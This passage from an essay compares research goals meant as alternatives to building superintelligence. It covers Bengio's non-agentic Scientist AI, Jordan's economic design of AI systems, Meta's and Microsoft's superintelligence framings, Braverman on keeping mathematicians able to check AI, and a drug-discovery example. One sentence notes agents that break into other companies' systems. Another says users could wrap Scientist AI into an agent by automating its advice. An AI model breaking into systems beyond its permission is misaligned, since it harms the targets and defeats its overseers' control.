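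Bengio's Scientist AI would avoid agency but not superhuman ability. It is meant to understand the world better than people do, and one of its intended uses is research into whether anyone can build superintelligent agents safely. However, it may be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which of 100 actions would be most likely to make a rival company fail, take that action, and ask again the next day. A short program could automate these steps. The design removes the danger that the system develops such aims by itself, but it doesn't stop users from pursuing them.

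### AI as part of markets and culture

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to treating intelligence as something inside one machine. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (July 2025), he argues that using human cognition as the baseline overlooks how much of human intelligence is social. He wants a new engineering field that combines computing and statistics with economics to design whole systems with social welfare as an explicit aim.

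One of his research problems shows what this could mean. A regulator wants to approve only drugs that work, but the company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. Suppose a trial costs $20 million, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and approval is worth $1 billion. Testing a drug it knows is useless then brings the company an expected $50 million, more than the trial costs, so it has a reason to try. If the regulator requires two independent trials, the chance of passing both by luck is 0.25% and the expected return drops to $2.5 million, far less than the cost. A better prediction algorithm would not fix the one-trial rule, because the problem is the incentive the rule gives companies to test useless drugs.

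The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made a related argument in *Science* in March 2025. They described large AI models as cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. On this view, the useful research questions are social, such as whether a model makes a society's ideas more varied or more alike, and who gains when it summarises other people's work.

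"Social welfare" is as vague as human "benefit", which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept as an overarching goal. Individual designs are much easier to judge, because researchers can count how many useless drugs reach trials under each rule, or how much money a music service passes on to musicians. So this proposal works better as a way of choosing many specific goals than as a single goal.

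Jordan's proposal would also still apply to general systems, since a market needs rules whether its participants are people or machines. The cultural account has held up less well as a description of the technology. It fits a chatbot that summarises the internet better than it fits agents that work for days and break into other companies' systems, which libraries and price systems have never done. Neither proposal would prevent superhuman AI. Jordan's methods might become more important if it arrived, because someone would have to design incentives for systems that know more than their supervisors.

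### Companies that keep the word

Meta and Microsoft have each proposed their own version of superintelligence as a goal. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue "personal superintelligence", which would help each person achieve their own aims. He contrasted this with using superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. That November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted it to stay within limits and concentrate on particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy.

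The adjectives describe who should benefit or stay in control, not what the system must be able to do, so both goals keep most of the vagueness of superintelligence. Zuckerberg's version is especially hard to measure, because a company can easily count the hours people spend with its product but can't easily tell whether they became who they wanted to be.

Suleyman's medical goal is more concrete. Microsoft had reported in June 2025 that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for doctors. The comparison was unfair because the doctors had to work without colleagues, books or AI, but other people can at least dispute the result. Defined this way, his goal is close to the specialists that Belova and colleagues propose.

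Both goals can survive commercial competition, since the companies pursuing them are among the main competitors. Both are also openly meant to lead to superhuman AI. The important question about Microsoft's version is whether the company would keep its AI bounded if a rival removed its own limits and pulled ahead, since that is when the promise would matter most.

### Deciding what is worth knowing

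The last alternative is a goal for people rather than machines. AI can now prove theorems faster than mathematicians can read them. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest essay on Aaronson's blog, the Princeton mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) says he thinks his colleagues spend too much time asking what will happen to their field and should instead ask what they want to happen to it.

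He argues that a hard proof used to show that a statement was true, that its author was talented and, usually, that the question had been worth asking. Now that proofs are easy to produce, people have to decide separately whether a question is worth asking. Nearly all true statements are useless, he argues, and a theorem's significance comes from the value people give it. He compares proofs to gold, since appraisers could fairly cut the price of gold the same day someone invented alchemy. AI can help explore a question, but he calls people "the ultimate reference point" rather than a competitor for AI to catch.

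Braverman also gives a practical reason to keep training mathematicians. A society that lets machines do most of its thinking needs many people who can question the results, in government and industry as well as in universities. By his count, US mathematics has only about 8,000 academic researchers, so continuing to train mathematicians would be a cheap precaution.

Mathematicians disagree about whether their purpose is understanding, competition, joy or applications, and Braverman is content to let them argue. His goal is therefore no clearer than AGI, though parts of it are measurable. Examiners could test whether a student can explain why a machine's proof works, find a mistake planted in it, or use its main idea on a different problem. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a good subject.

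Being outperformed by AI wouldn't make this goal pointless. People still play chess, although every phone plays better, because they value playing. But universities pay mathematicians, and they might stop if the main product were the mathematicians' understanding. The argument from oversight also has a limit, because people who learned mathematics by hand can supervise AI only while they can follow what it does, and the Riemann proof was at first far too long for anyone to read. Under Braverman's goal, superhuman AI would remain, and research would aim to keep people capable of deciding what to do with it.

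### One drug, three research programmes

Suppose a company wants a drug for lung scarring. It suspects that a certain protein causes the scarring, and it has 1,000 molecules that might block the protein but can afford to make and test only 50. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the choice of goal would change the work.

A drug company that aimed at augmentation would give its chemists an AI system that ranks molecules, and let them choose. Suppose chemists alone would pick 6 molecules that work, the AI alone 16, and chemists who can overrule the AI 12. Compared only with unaided chemists, the programme would look like a great success, because it doubled the number of working molecules. But letting the chemists overrule the ranking also lost the company four good molecules. It would probably do better to leave the ranking to the AI and ask the chemists something the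 data doesn't cover, such as which of the 16 a frail patient could tolerate taking every day for years.

With specialised services, the company would use separate systems to search the literature, design molecules, predict side effects, plan experiments and analyse the results. Drexler used biomedical research as an example because an agent told to improve human health would need a concept of human welfare, while a system that predicts whether a molecule binds to a protein would not.

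Belova and colleagues would add robots to run the experiments and feed the results back into the shared knowledge graph. They cite a project in which five laboratories on three continents, connected to one planning system, found 21 new materials for lasers. They admit that AI control of laboratory equipment is still at the demonstration stage.

Errors can build up as each system passes its work to the next. If each of the five systems is right 95% of the time and any error spoils the result, the whole chain is right only 77% of the time. A final check that caught four out of five failures would raise that to about 95%. Engineers could also find out which system had failed, which is much harder when one large model does everything.

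Scientist AI would start earlier, with the suspicion about the protein. It might assign a 60% probability to the theory that the protein causes the scarring, and 40% to the theory that scarring produces the protein. The company could then block the protein in a sample of lung tissue. Scarring has a 90% chance of falling if the first theory is right, and a 20% chance if the second is right. A fall in scarring would raise the first theory's probability from 60% to 87%. No fall would cut it to 16%, and the company could drop the project before making any of the 50 molecules. People would decide whether to run the experiment and what to do next.

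A rival that wanted the fastest result might give one general agent a budget and access to a robotic laboratory. This would save the days that the other three programmes spend on meetings and handovers. That could decide who wins in the software industry, but here every programme still faces years of trials in patients, so losing three weeks to human decisions matters very little. The safer goals therefore put a company at the least disadvantage in fields like medicine, where the physical work is slow, and at the most in AI research itself, where a competitor can use each week saved to save more.
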